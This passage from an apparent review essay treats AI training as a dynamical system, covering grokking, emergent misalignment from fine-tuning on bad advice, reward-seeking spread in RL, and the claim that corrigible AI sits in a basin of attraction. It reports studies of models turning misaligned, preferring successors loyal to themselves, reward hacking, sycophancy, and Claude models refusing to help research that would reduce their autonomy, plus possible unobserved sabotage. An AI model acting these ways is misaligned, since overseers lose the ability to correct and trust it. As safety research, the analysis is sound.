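The formula describes a Bayesian learner, which weighs all solutions at once given n examples. These networks were instead trained with gradients, which change a single set of weights a little at a time, so training may never reach a solution with higher posterior probability. Carroll and colleagues suppose that some "as-yet-unknown principle" gives loss and λ a similar role over training time, and Elliott and colleagues call the link to stages in ordinary training conjectural.

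In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) treat the Bayesian learner as a model of training and test its predictions. One is that the influence of one training example on another can peak or change sign when the learner is divided between two solutions. They tested this on a small network that learned to distinguish animals from plants, and later mammals from birds. The dog example first helped the network learn about sparrows and later hindered it. Influences peaked as the network began to learn each distinction.

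The prediction succeeded here, but that doesn't show that the Bayesian picture is needed. Lee and colleagues also derived such changes in influence analytically from what the network had learned at each point in training, without assuming two competing solutions. Retraining without the dog gave similar curves.

### How reliable the estimates of λ are

For most networks, nobody can calculate λ exactly. Researchers usually estimate it by moving the weights randomly around their trained values, with a pull towards low loss, and multiplying the average rise in loss by the strength of the pull. For a loss of w² with no other constraint, this gives exactly 1/2.

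Ji and colleagues tested the method in Pythia 1B on a bracket-matching task. Under standard settings, the method moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer described the neighbourhood of the trained model. When they kept the weights close enough to their trained values to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected little except the strength of that constraint.

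They then measured the loss directly in a region where the predictions stayed the same. The loss there was almost exactly quadratic, and the estimate amounted to counting the directions in which the loss curves more steeply than some threshold. The count kept growing as they lowered the threshold, rising about 16-fold for a 100-fold reduction, because no gap separated steep directions from flat ones. An estimate for a model of this size therefore depends heavily on the chosen settings.

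Estimates of λ from the middle of training have further problems because the weights are usually not at a minimum. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) shows that on a plain slope the usual method gives a negative estimate, even though λ can never be negative. Estimating λ from how much the loss varies avoids this, but also picks up noise from measuring the loss on small batches of data.

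In small networks trained on handwritten digits, Cai estimated that this noise made up 77.5 per cent of the measured variance at epoch 40 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). In all five runs, the uncorrected curve fell between epochs 40 and 100, while the corrected curve reached a trough in mid-training and then rose. Someone using the uncorrected curve to identify stages would have missed this turning point. Even after correction, the value equals λ only if the weights are at a minimum, because a slope also makes the loss vary.

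Exact results may help calibrate estimates of λ. *Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More and colleagues, 2026) derives λ for the query and key matrices of an attention block under certain assumptions. If each matrix is 100 by 10, the two have 2,000 weights in total, and λ is 950 when the learned pattern uses all ten dimensions. It would be 1,000 if the data determined every weight. An estimator that fails to recover such values can't be trusted on a language model.

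### Grokking

In grokking, a network learns its training examples early, does badly on new examples for a long time, and then suddenly gets them right. Researchers usually study it with modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. If they wrap around at 53, then 50 + 10 is 7.

Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a one-layer transformer solves this task by representing numbers with waves, so that addition becomes movement around a circle. They also proposed progress measures that track how far the circuit that does this has formed. Lavie and colleagues list that work among efforts to track abilities continuously. Accuracy on new examples can therefore jump while the underlying circuit develops gradually, much as exact-match scores can jump while a model's per-token accuracy improves steadily.

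Other researchers have nevertheless derived phase transitions for simplified versions of grokking. Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022) solved two models exactly in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, and derived formulas for the probability of grokking and how long it takes. Rubin and colleagues (2024) linked grokking to a first-order transition in two-layer networks.

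Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as basin selection. In their account, the memorising and generalising solutions both have nearly zero training loss, but the generalising one has a lower λ, so Bayesian learning favours it. They derive formulas for λ in a two-layer network with K hidden units that adds numbers modulo p. λ is at most pK/2 for the memorising solution, and equals K(3p − 1)/2 for the generalising one if every unit computes something different.

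With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the values in the main experiment, these formulas give at most 27,136 for memorising and 80,896 for generalising, the opposite of the order expected if the generalising solution is simpler. The comparison isn't fair, because the memorising formula holds the first layer fixed and counts only the output weights. The generalising value would also be lower if many units duplicated one another. But the formulas don't establish that the generalising solution is simpler, so that claim depends on measurements.

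Averaged over 100 seeds, the estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new examples increased. This fits the account, although the average doesn't show whether λ changes abruptly in any one run. An ordinary measure of curvature rose and fell in nearly the same way until the end of grokking. After that, λ kept falling while the curvature rose, so λ added information mainly once grokking was over.

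Even if the generalising solution has the lower λ, this can't explain the delay. The number of training examples stays fixed during grokking, and if the losses are equal, a Bayesian learner would prefer the generalising solution throughout. Cullen and colleagues therefore separate which solution is preferred from when training reaches it. Carroll and colleagues likewise say that the trade-off between loss and λ doesn't explain a move to a simpler solution, though the smaller terms in the formula might.

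A first-order transition could still be involved if the memorising solution is metastable. Water below its freezing point can stay liquid until a crystal happens to form, and a network might similarly keep memorising until training noise carries it over a barrier. The time of the jump should then vary widely between seeds, and no earlier measurement should predict it well. Progress measures that rise gradually suggest a slow drift instead, which should end at a more predictable time. Recording when each of several hundred runs groks, and whether its progress measures rose beforehand, would help distinguish the two.

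## Sudden misalignment during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, usually on a small set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored". Models fine-tuned on matched control data did not. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on subjects far from those examples. Some have reported that the change happens suddenly during fine-tuning and called it a phase transition.

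### What counts as misaligned

Models trained on insecure code often gave incoherent answers, so later experiments mostly used bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested one model of each kind on 168 unrelated prompts, with eight answers per prompt. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8 per cent of the time, the financial model 34.5 per cent and the sports model 27.3 per cent, so even a clearly affected model answers most questions normally.

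The share also depends on the test prompts. According to *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*, misalignment appears more readily when the test prompts are structured like the training prompts and when they leave more room for a coherent harmful answer. An order parameter based on this share therefore describes both the model and the particular prompts used to test it.

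Whether misalignment looks sudden also depends on a cut-off. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Suppose alignment scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, and the average falls steadily from 75 to 60, 45 and 30. The share of answers scoring below 30 then rises from 0.1 per cent to 2, 16 and 50 per cent. A steady decline can therefore look like a sudden collapse, which is the same objection about metrics raised in the section on model size.

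*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* also uses a continuous measure, which is how much fine-tuning raises the likelihood of a fixed bad answer relative to a fixed good one. This relative likelihood rose for nine of ten validation pairs in each of the three models. Plotting it at every checkpoint would show whether it jumps too, or whether only the share of answers past the cut-off jumps.

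### A turn in the weights

The best-known claim of a phase transition comes from Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They trained very small adapters. An adapter leaves the model's own weights frozen and adds a small trainable correction to them. The smallest kind, a rank-1 adapter, receives a vector x and adds

c (a·x) b,

where a and b are vectors that training adjusts and c is a fixed scale. The vector a determines how strongly the adapter responds to an input, and b is the direction in which it pushes the model's activations. The state is therefore a and b, plus the training program's running averages, and the update rule is training on the bad examples.

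According to Rao and colleagues, Turner and colleagues identified a minimal direction of this kind that produces emergent misalignment, and a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned regimes. Part of the evidence is a measure of how sharply one of these vectors turns during training. It uses the vector's position at a given step and its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the lines from the middle position to the other two. The cosine is −1 if the vector is moving straight ahead, 0 if it turns a right angle and 1 if it doubles back.

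This measure can also peak when the vector isn't turning. If the vector only jitters randomly around one point, the measure averages about 0.5. Rao and colleagues guard against this by leaving out steps where the vector barely moved.

We can't infer when behaviour changes from a turn, even a real one. Arnold and Lörch (2025) proposed order parameters for behaviour and found that it shifts after the peak in gradient size, the steepness of the loss at the current weights. This is unsurprising if the behaviour appears only once most of the change in the weights is complete. A quantity that follows an S-shaped curve changes fastest halfway up, so a behaviour that requires it to be 90 per cent of the way up must appear later.

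Experimenters can also multiply a saved adapter by a constant before testing it, which exaggerates what it has learned. If behaviour jumps only in the amplified model, the harmful direction is already present at that checkpoint, but the unamplified model doesn't yet behave much differently.

As with induction heads, training time is the quantity that varies here. The change also occurs with only two trainable vectors, so a bifurcation or a slow escape from a saddle point is a more natural explanation than a large-system limit. The case for a phase transition would require varying a control parameter, such as the share of bad examples in the training data, and showing that the change sharpens as the model or the adapter grows.

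### Trying to repeat it

Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using adapters of rank 1 and rank 32, on 6,000 financial questions that each had a risky and a safe answer. They trained on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again, for about 700 steps each time.

The risky answers produced broad misalignment. The turning measure spiked near step 200 of the first phase, but the spike didn't coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. In the later phases, the measure rose and fell in waves with no similar spike, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

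This is weaker evidence against the turn as a general sign of misalignment than it first appears. Rao and colleagues compare the spike from a rank-1 run with misalignment scores from rank-32 runs. They also tested behaviour at only every 25th checkpoint, so they could time it much less precisely than the turn. Because they used only one model, their results can't show whether the change sharpens with model size.

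They also found that 40 safe examples were at first enough to realign the model, which then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. This looked like hysteresis, where the outcome depends on history as well as present conditions, as in the finger-wagging experiment. Hysteresis would have been good evidence for two attractors.

But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. The apparent resistance had come largely from this superficial difference in length.

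Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared misalignment with training loss instead of training steps, mostly in Qwen models with 32 billion weights. In most cases misalignment rose smoothly as the loss fell, with some fluctuations. Misalignment could still change suddenly over time, because the loss itself can fall suddenly, and in some of their runs it dropped quickly and then levelled off. But the result suggests that how much the model has learned from the bad data is a better guide to misalignment than any particular moment in training.

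### The general solution and the narrow one

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice often becomes harmful in general, which is puzzling because it could fit the data by becoming harmful only about medicine. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises an explanation from Soligo and colleagues (2026): models fine-tuned on different bad data converge on a shared direction for general misalignment because the general solution is more stable and has a lower loss than the narrow one.

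A test for a basin has to keep the data fixed and vary the starting weights, because changing the data changes the update rule. Convergence from different datasets therefore doesn't establish a basin. The length-matched experiment by Rao and colleagues comes a little closer, since fine-tuning on the same risky advice misaligned both the original model and the realigned one. But it used only two starting points and compared the models' behaviour rather than their weights.

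Perturbation tests of stability measure a different property. Experimenters typically add noise to the trained weights and record how much the loss rises. Suppose the loss is w² near the general solution and 9w² near the narrow one, where w is the weight's distance from the solution. Moving the weight 0.1 away from the solution raises the loss by 0.01 for the general solution and 0.09 for the narrow one, so the general solution counts as more stable.

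If training then continues with a learning rate of 0.05, each step multiplies the deviation by 0.9 near the general solution and by 0.1 near the narrow one, so the "less stable" narrow solution recovers from the push much faster. With a learning rate above about 0.11, the steps near the narrow solution overshoot by more each time, and training leaves it. These measurements therefore show the width of a low-loss region, which need not be a basin of attraction, as noted in the previous section.

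The width of the region around the general solution may still help explain why training ends there. A wide region is easier to reach, noise is less likely to push the weights out of it, and singular learning theory gives a Bayesian version of the same preference. One could test whether the narrow solution has its own basin by starting from it, removing whatever kept it narrow, and continuing to train on the same bad data. If the model stays narrow, there are two attractors, but if it drifts to general misalignment, it had stayed narrow only because of what was removed.

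In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues searched for an alternative solution by changing how the learning rate rises and falls during training, which can move the weights from one low-loss region to another. They tried 29 such schedules on one model and one dataset, and none gave clearly better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. Small differences appeared, but the largest shrank as the number of test answers grew, as chance differences do. Comparing 29 runs also involves 406 pairs, which makes it more likely that some will differ by chance.

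Zhang and colleagues conclude that the runs may all have ended in the same minimum, or in different minima that all produce misalignment. Either outcome would be consistent with a strong pull toward general misalignment. But every run started from the same weights, so the search provides little evidence about how far that pull extends.

Fine-tuning might instead just push the model back toward how it behaved before it became an assistant. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2025), which Rao and colleagues cite, argues that models tend to revert toward their pretraining, and that larger models do so more strongly. If this were all that happened in emergent misalignment, the misaligned model should do badly on the same questions as the original pretrained model. Zhang and colleagues compared the two question by question and found an average correlation of about 0.3, which accounts for roughly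 9 per cent of the variation. So pretraining seems to have some influence, but the bad data must determine much of the model's final behaviour.

All these descriptions depend on continued training. Once training stops, the weights no longer change, so every setting of them is a resting point. Anyone who says that a model is in an "aligned basin" in weight space therefore has to specify the training data that would return it there.

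### How traits spread in reinforcement learning

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI paper, reports that misalignment took substantially more steps to appear with reinforcement learning than with fine-tuning on fixed examples. One reason may be that reinforcement learning can reward only what the model itself writes, so a trait the model rarely shows spreads slowly at first.

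Evolutionary biologists have a simple rule for the spread of a trait, the replicator equation. Let p be the share of answers with the trait, and let R₁ and R₀ be the average rewards of answers with and without it. In one version of the rule, each update changes the odds as follows:

p/(1 − p) → e^(η(R₁ − R₀)) × p/(1 − p),

where η sets the size of the update. Suppose the trait starts in one answer in a million and each update raises its odds by 10 per cent. It reaches 1 per cent of answers after 97 updates, 50 per cent after 145 and 99 per cent after 193. As when the toy map leaves zero, growth by a constant factor looks like a plateau and then a jump.

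This rule has attractors in the exact sense. If the trait earns more reward, p = 1 is an attractor and p = 0 is a repeller. If it earns less, the two swap roles. Changing the reward scheme so that R₁ − R₀ changes sign therefore produces a bifurcation.

Real models are more complicated because all their behaviours share the same weights. Rewarding one answer changes others, and a trait can spread just because it tends to accompany something that earns reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for this called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes quantitatively the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the paper reports tests across different training pipelines and models. (The theory that Elliott and colleagues tested with the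 cheese-seeking agent concerns which policy is preferred, not which pressures spread a trait.)

The framework predicts that, for the same total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake. The replicator rule gives a rough idea of why. Suppose each of 1,000 updates raises the odds of whatever it rewards by 1 per cent. With a single environment, a general strategy and a habit specific to that environment both get all 1,000 updates, so whichever was more common at the start stays ahead. With ten environments, the general strategy still gets 1,000 updates and its odds grow about 21,000-fold, while each environment-specific habit gets 100 and its odds grow only 2.7-fold.

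*Physics of RL*, which uses a separate toy model, also predicts that sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even if it starts out rarer. The boundary between the two outcomes is close to a straight line when starting probability and variety are both plotted on logarithmic axes, so each tenfold drop in starting probability requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor. This plot is much closer to a physicist's phase diagram than a curve over training time is, because it compares the outcomes of separate runs under different conditions, although the boundary has so far been found only in a toy model.

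Evidence from trained models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a test in which they taught versions of o3 that its grader rewarded one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in reinforcement learning more often did what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) used the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Both studies compare different amounts of training, so neither tests the prediction about variety. Testing it would mean training several models for the same time on different numbers of environments.

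### Early warning

If misalignment did arrive through a phase transition, developers could look for the warning signs that physicists know, but these depend on the kind of transition. As a second-order transition approaches, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances. For the magnet with no outside field and the update rule m = tanh(m/T), a small disturbance from m = 0 halves every step at T = 2, about every seven steps at T = 1.1, and about every 70 steps at T = 1.01. A first-order transition, like the magnet's flip at T = 0.5, may happen without this slowing.

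To use slow recovery as a warning, a developer would have to disturb the weights at successive checkpoints and measure how quickly further training undoes the disturbance. Some quantity, such as the share of bad examples, would also have to gradually approach a critical value.

The warning signs researchers have examined are simpler. Gradient size is easy to monitor, but Rao and colleagues found only one spike within a phase, near step 200, and considered it spurious. Gradients were larger on risky answers than on safe ones. That might be useful, or it might only reflect other differences between the answers, such as length.

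A better candidate is the narrow behaviour itself. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, scores on a test for code vulnerabilities rose above baseline before scores on the tests for broader misalignment did. The paper says only that narrow misalignment "may emerge slightly before" the broad kind, and the order could also reflect how sensitive each test is. The choice of test also matters. Rao and colleagues saw no strong signal on a standard benchmark of harmful requests, because emergent misalignment mainly affects answers to harmless questions.

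Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations on the test prompts before fine-tuning to predict how badly it would answer each one afterwards. The predictions explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation. A developer could use them to choose which questions to watch, but not to predict when the answers will go wrong.

Reinforcement learning may be easier to forecast. Yuchen et al., in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that the main part of the change in the weights grows linearly throughout training, across 13 models and 10 algorithms. By extrapolating from early checkpoints, they kept more than 96 per cent of reasoning performance with up to 2.5 times less training. But steady movement in the weights can produce a sudden change in behaviour, and reasoning scores don't show whether the same extrapolation would predict a rare harmful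 trait.

For a rare trait, large samples may be more useful than any theory of transitions. In the replicator example, about one answer in a thousand has the trait after 73 updates. A test with 400 answers, the number Rao and colleagues used, would miss it two times out of three, while a test with 5,000 would almost always find it. Developers could then measure again at update 97, calculate the growth rate, and forecast that half of all answers will have the trait by about update 145. The forecast works only if the growth rate stays roughly constant, which they could check with a third measurement.

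## The claim that corrigible AI sits in a basin of attraction

The best-known basin of attraction in AI safety would draw an AI towards good behaviour, unlike the training in the previous section, which pushes a model away from it. An AI is corrigible if it helps the people in charge of it find and correct its mistakes. In *Corrigibility* (2017), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a sufficiently corrigible AI will tend to become more corrigible, so there is a "broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes".

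Researchers usually expect an AI to protect its goals. An AI that wants X will build successors that want X, because those successors will bring about more X. If its developers meant it to want Y, the mistake persists, and it may grow if each generation copies the last one imperfectly.

Christiano instead describes an AI that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. The overseer wants the AI to turn off when someone presses the off button, so it does. The AI may be wrong about some of the overseer's other preferences. But even with a rough idea of them, it can tell that the overseer would want it to understand them better, so it will build successors that do.

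Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of along a balance beam. He cautions that some small changes to a mind would still make it lose its corrigibility, and that corrigibility learned from examples may fail in unfamiliar situations. The argument also doesn't cover an AI that is corrigible only because it shares its overseer's long-term goals, since a slight difference in those goals would make the two adversaries.

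### Later versions

Max Harms proposed in 2024 that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal. As Jeremy Gillen (2025) describes it in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, the AI would aim to empower the people in charge without manipulating them. Harms excludes other goals because an AI would tend to defend them against change. An almost corrigible AI should let its creators make it more corrigible. The creators do most of the correcting in Harms's version, while in Christiano's the AI also contributes by building better successors.

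Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), cites Christiano's hope that there is a crisp distinction between an AI that is truly corrigible and one that only appears to be. If there is, corrigibility learned in training might carry over to new situations.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) extends the idea to a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AIs take over nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors. Corrigibility alone isn't enough, because the AIs must also be wise and competent enough to make each generation better at this work. The post says it is unclear how this basin works or whether it is real, but expresses fair confidence that something like it is.

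### The claim as a dynamical system

The AI's dispositions are the natural candidate for the state. But how these dispositions change also depends on what the overseers notice, what they want and which tools they have, so either the state has to include these factors or an experimenter has to hold them fixed.

There are at least three candidates for the update rule: humans retrain the AI, the AI modifies itself, or the AI builds a successor. An AI could be in a basin under one rule but not another. For example, it might accept retraining but make poor choices when building a successor.

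Descriptions of the attractor also vary. Christiano refers to acceptable outcomes and to the overseer's preferences, while Harms refers to true corrigibility. Christiano describes the basin's boundary only by saying that the AI has to be "close enough". The argument gives a reason to expect correction in the right direction, but it includes no estimate of how strong the correction is, how many new errors each round introduces, or where the boundary lies.

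A toy model shows why these omissions matter. Let x be how far an AI deviates from what its overseers want. It cooperates fully with correction at x = 0, not at all at x = 1, and obstructs it beyond that. Each round of correction removes up to half the deviation, depending on how far the AI cooperates, and adds some new error b:

x → x − 0.5x(1 − x) + b.

If b is zero, x = 0 is an attractor and its basin extends up to x = 1. If b is 0.08, the attractor is at 0.2 and the boundary at 0.8, so the AI never becomes perfect but stays fairly good. At b = 0.125, the attractor and the boundary meet at 0.5. For larger b there is no attractor, and every AI eventually drifts away, even one that starts out cooperating fully. An AI's willingness to be corrected therefore doesn't guarantee a basin, because correction also has to remove errors faster than new ones arrive.

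A real AI can also go wrong in many ways at once, and an attractor requires small deviations to shrink in every direction. If there were 1,000 independent directions and each had a 99.9 per cent chance of being stable, the chance that all were stable would be 37 per cent. Christiano answers that likely errors cover only a small part of the space of possible minds, and that developers should design AIs so that their likely successors stay in the basin. This is reasonable, but it means developers have to engineer the basin.

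### Errors that nobody recognises

Gillen's main objection is that correction will stall once further tests reveal little about the problems that remain. Suppose you have to build a cargo ship that can survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, but you can only test it on a lake. You will soon fix the leaks and the drag. Most of the difficulty is working out how the ocean differs from the lake, and more lake tests don't help much with that.

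Developers test an AI before it has done years of research, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own goals. If it behaves badly in a test, they can train the behaviour away, but they may not know whether they removed the cause or only taught the AI to pass the test. Even a cooperative AI can't easily tell them what it will be like under conditions it hasn't met, because it is also guessing.

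In dynamical terms, deviations in some directions would neither shrink nor grow. Suppose an AI has 6 units of visible deviation and 4 of hidden deviation, and each round of correction halves the visible part. After five rounds, the visible part is about 0.2 and the hidden part is still 4. The developers would see rapid convergence, but the AI could settle at any of a set of resting points that differ in their hidden faults, like the points on the rodent compass's ring.

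*Conditional misalignment* (2026) provides some evidence for this pattern. The experimenters made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by training it on insecure code, then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Misaligned answers to the standard questions fell to almost zero. But when the model was given a system prompt about coding, which resembled the original bad data, a substantial share of its answers to two of the eight questions were still misaligned.

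Christiano defends the claim by arguing that it is easier to predict whether an overseer would object to a manipulative plan than to devise the plan, and that smarter AIs should be better at this prediction. His argument is plausible for deception, but less so for a fault that neither the AI nor the overseer would recognise as a fault.

*How might we safely pass the buck to AI* suggests using a varied population of simulated safety researchers, whose members would fail in slightly different ways and could notice and fix one another's faults. If five of them each missed a fault half the time, independently, all five would miss it about 3 per cent of the time. But AIs built by similar methods from similar data would probably miss many of the same faults.

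A reader of Gillen's post asked why the AI couldn't report a problem when it first starts to run into it, before the problem takes over. Gillen agreed that this could happen but expected most such changes to be fast, as when a person realises they don't endorse a habit. The reader replied that people often lose their religion in stages over a long period. Gillen accepted the comparison, with the developers as a pastor trying to catch the doubts early, but added that each stage can be sudden.

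Models seem able to recognise some of their faults. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models' self-assessments track both their misalignment and its later correction. This gives some support to the basin claim, but describing a fault when asked is easier than volunteering it, and the experimenters had deliberately trained these faults in.

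Gillen tried to list faults that would pass every test and cause trouble later, and concludes from this that iterative correction is nearly certain to fail. That seems too confident, since a long list of possible faults doesn't show how likely they are. The criticism of the basin image is stronger, and Harms now accepts that the image makes careful iteration look easier than it is likely to be, while still favouring corrigibility as the target.

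### When the rule changes

As AIs become more capable, they change how correction works. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a revised improvement mechanism may have different preferences or laxer standards for accepting changes, so any guarantee about the old mechanism needs checking again. The basin can therefore move or disappear, leaving an AI outside it even if the AI's own state hasn't changed.

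Suppose more capable AIs make larger changes to their successors, and b in the toy model rises from 0.08 to 0.13. The attractor disappears, but an AI that starts with a deviation of 0.2 takes about 50 rounds to reach 0.8, and spends about 30 of them between 0.4 and 0.6. For much of that time, the deviation would barely change from one round to the next, and developers might conclude that it was stable.

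Christiano replies that a corrigible AI will keep trying to manage such drift unless the drift is large enough to disrupt corrigibility. Redwood Research compares the effort needed to stay in the basin with the effort spent on capabilities, and says the ratio of the first to the second could be anything from negligible to ten or more. AIs in the basin could help by gaining time, for instance through agreements with rivals.

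The post tentatively estimates a better than 90 per cent chance that a good initial set of AIs would manage the risks, given a small or moderate lead over rivals, such as a month. This estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation, and it assumes developers have already made sure the first AIs aren't scheming against them.

### Corrigibility and goals

A further objection is that accepting correction conflicts with pursuing goals at all. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* (2026) summarises the argument that a rational agent should resist changes to its preferences, because the changed agent would do less to satisfy the current ones. As an AI gets better at reasoning, it might therefore conclude that it should resist correction.

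Christiano replies that this objection doesn't apply to an AI that acts on its overseer's preferences, because the overseer has preferences about whether the AI protects itself. The reply works if training produces such an AI. If training instead produces an AI that has its own goal and merely defers to people in familiar situations, the objection still applies.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has worried that an AI that seems corrigible while it is less intelligent than people might behave in extreme ways once it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle. Christiano expects corrigibility to shape how the AI reasons, so it would not be a separate principle to reconsider. They disagree largely about how future AIs will work internally, and examining the word "basin" more closely won't resolve that.

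In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Wei Dai (2022) raises the separate problem that the overseer's own values may be distorted, perhaps by ideology or a liking for advisers who agree. An AI that converges on what the overseer wants would inherit the distortion. To end up with good values, the overseer and the AI together would have to be in a second basin, around the values the overseer would be right to have. But if that basin exists, it would also help AIs that try to learn human values directly, so corrigibility would lose some of its advantage.

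One reader answered that the second basin may be narrow in some directions and wide in others, so people could stay in it if they were careful. Another argued that corrigibility at least avoids locking in a wrong guess. Dai doubted both replies, because almost nobody was working on how to be careful, and overseers with bad habits of thought could lock in their own mistakes.

### What models do when they can shape a successor

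Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open models on statements about what "I" refers to for them, such as their weights or their goals. The statements contained no preferences or intentions. Each model then imagined that it had built a more capable successor and chose how to configure it. The table gives the average percentage of responses.

| What the model was taught that it is | Successor follows the operator | Successor continues the model | Successor obeys the model first |
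|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Its weights | 85 | 11 | 4 |
| Its running process | 86 | 10 | 4 |
| Its model family | 43 | 48 | 8 |
| Its goal | 46 | 44 | 10 |
| Its preferences | 41 | 43 | 17 |

The unmodified models behaved much as Christiano would hope. But in three of the five cases, a fairly small amount of training that didn't mention successors' loyalties more than halved the share that chose the operator. Such training can therefore overcome whatever leads unmodified models to choose the operator.

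The unmodified models' answers to another question were less reassuring. When they had to choose between a successor with their own preferences and one with different preferences, they chose their own 98 per cent of the time. This resembles the behaviour of the ordinary goal-preserving agent in Christiano's argument. However, the question didn't say that the models' preferences were flawed or offer the overseer's preferences as an alternative. All the answers were also forced choices about imaginary situations, and each model had only one training seed.

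Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used more realistic tasks in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They asked GPT-5 and three Claude models to act as research assistants at an AI company and help monitor or change a model, often their own model. Some tasks aimed to reduce self-preservation or alter particular values. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help, particularly when the research would reduce models' autonomy or contribute to their own training.

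An open refusal is much safer than sabotage, because the developers know about it and can do the work another way. But Christiano's argument depends on AIs that help with correction, and an AI that refuses does not pull towards the attractor. Souly and colleagues also warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it.

A flawed model may also pass on its flaws unintentionally. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training a model on misaligned models' descriptions of themselves can make it at least as misaligned as training it on the original bad data. A model's honest description of its flaws could therefore help developers but harm the next model if it were used as training data.

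Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, come closest to measuring a step of the dynamics. They gave 108 models deliberate flaws, used seven methods to retrain them to agree with their own outputs, and measured the flaws before and after. Reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how work is scored) fell in 80 per cent of runs with the two most effective methods. Emergent misalignment fell in about 75 per cent of runs with the two methods that worked best against it. Sycophancy, here confirming a user's wrong answer, fell in only 12 to 42 per cent of runs, depending on the method, so it usually got worse.

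Some of the methods generate several answers and train on the one with the highest score. Suppose 30 per cent of a model's answers are flawed and it keeps the highest-scoring of three. If flawed answers always score higher than sound ones, 66 per cent of the kept answers are flawed, but if they always score lower, only 3 per cent are. But training on the model's own outputs without selection accounted for much of the fall in the other flaws.

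If these trends continued over many rounds, good behaviour would be a saddle point, with sycophancy growing while reward hacking and emergent misalignment shrank. That would count against the basin claim, especially because overseers have trouble recognising that a sycophantic AI is faulty. But Africa and Mani measured only one round. Most of their methods also reward agreement without asking the model to look for mistakes, so the experiment tests self-training more than corrigibility.

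### What a test would measure

A direct test would start with models that have flaws of several kinds and sizes, and let each model help correct itself for perhaps ten rounds. The experimenters would measure each model's deviation from the intended behaviour before the first round and after every round. In the toy model with b = 0.08, a deviation of 0.5 falls to 0.455 in one round, while 0.9 rises to 0.935, so the basin's boundary lies between those two starting points. A deviation of 0.1 also rises, to 0.135, because the attractor is at 0.2. An almost perfect model that gets slightly worse therefore isn't evidence against a basin.

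The experimenters should measure deviation from the intended behaviour rather than from the initial model, using tests that play no part in the correction. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposed safeguard for self-improving models, compares the model at every cycle with the initial one, so that many small changes can't add up unnoticed. But if the initial model is flawed, repairing it also counts as drift. The experimenters should also plant some flaws that the people doing the correcting don't know about.

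The experimenters would also need a comparison in which the same developers correct the same flaws without the model's help. If the deviation shrinks just as fast, the developers' training accounts for the correction, and the model's corrigibility does not contribute to it. As with the push-and-return tests for text loops, repeated runs would show how much of any change is due to chance. The experimenters could then make the model more capable between rounds and check whether flaws that it used to help repair begin to grow.
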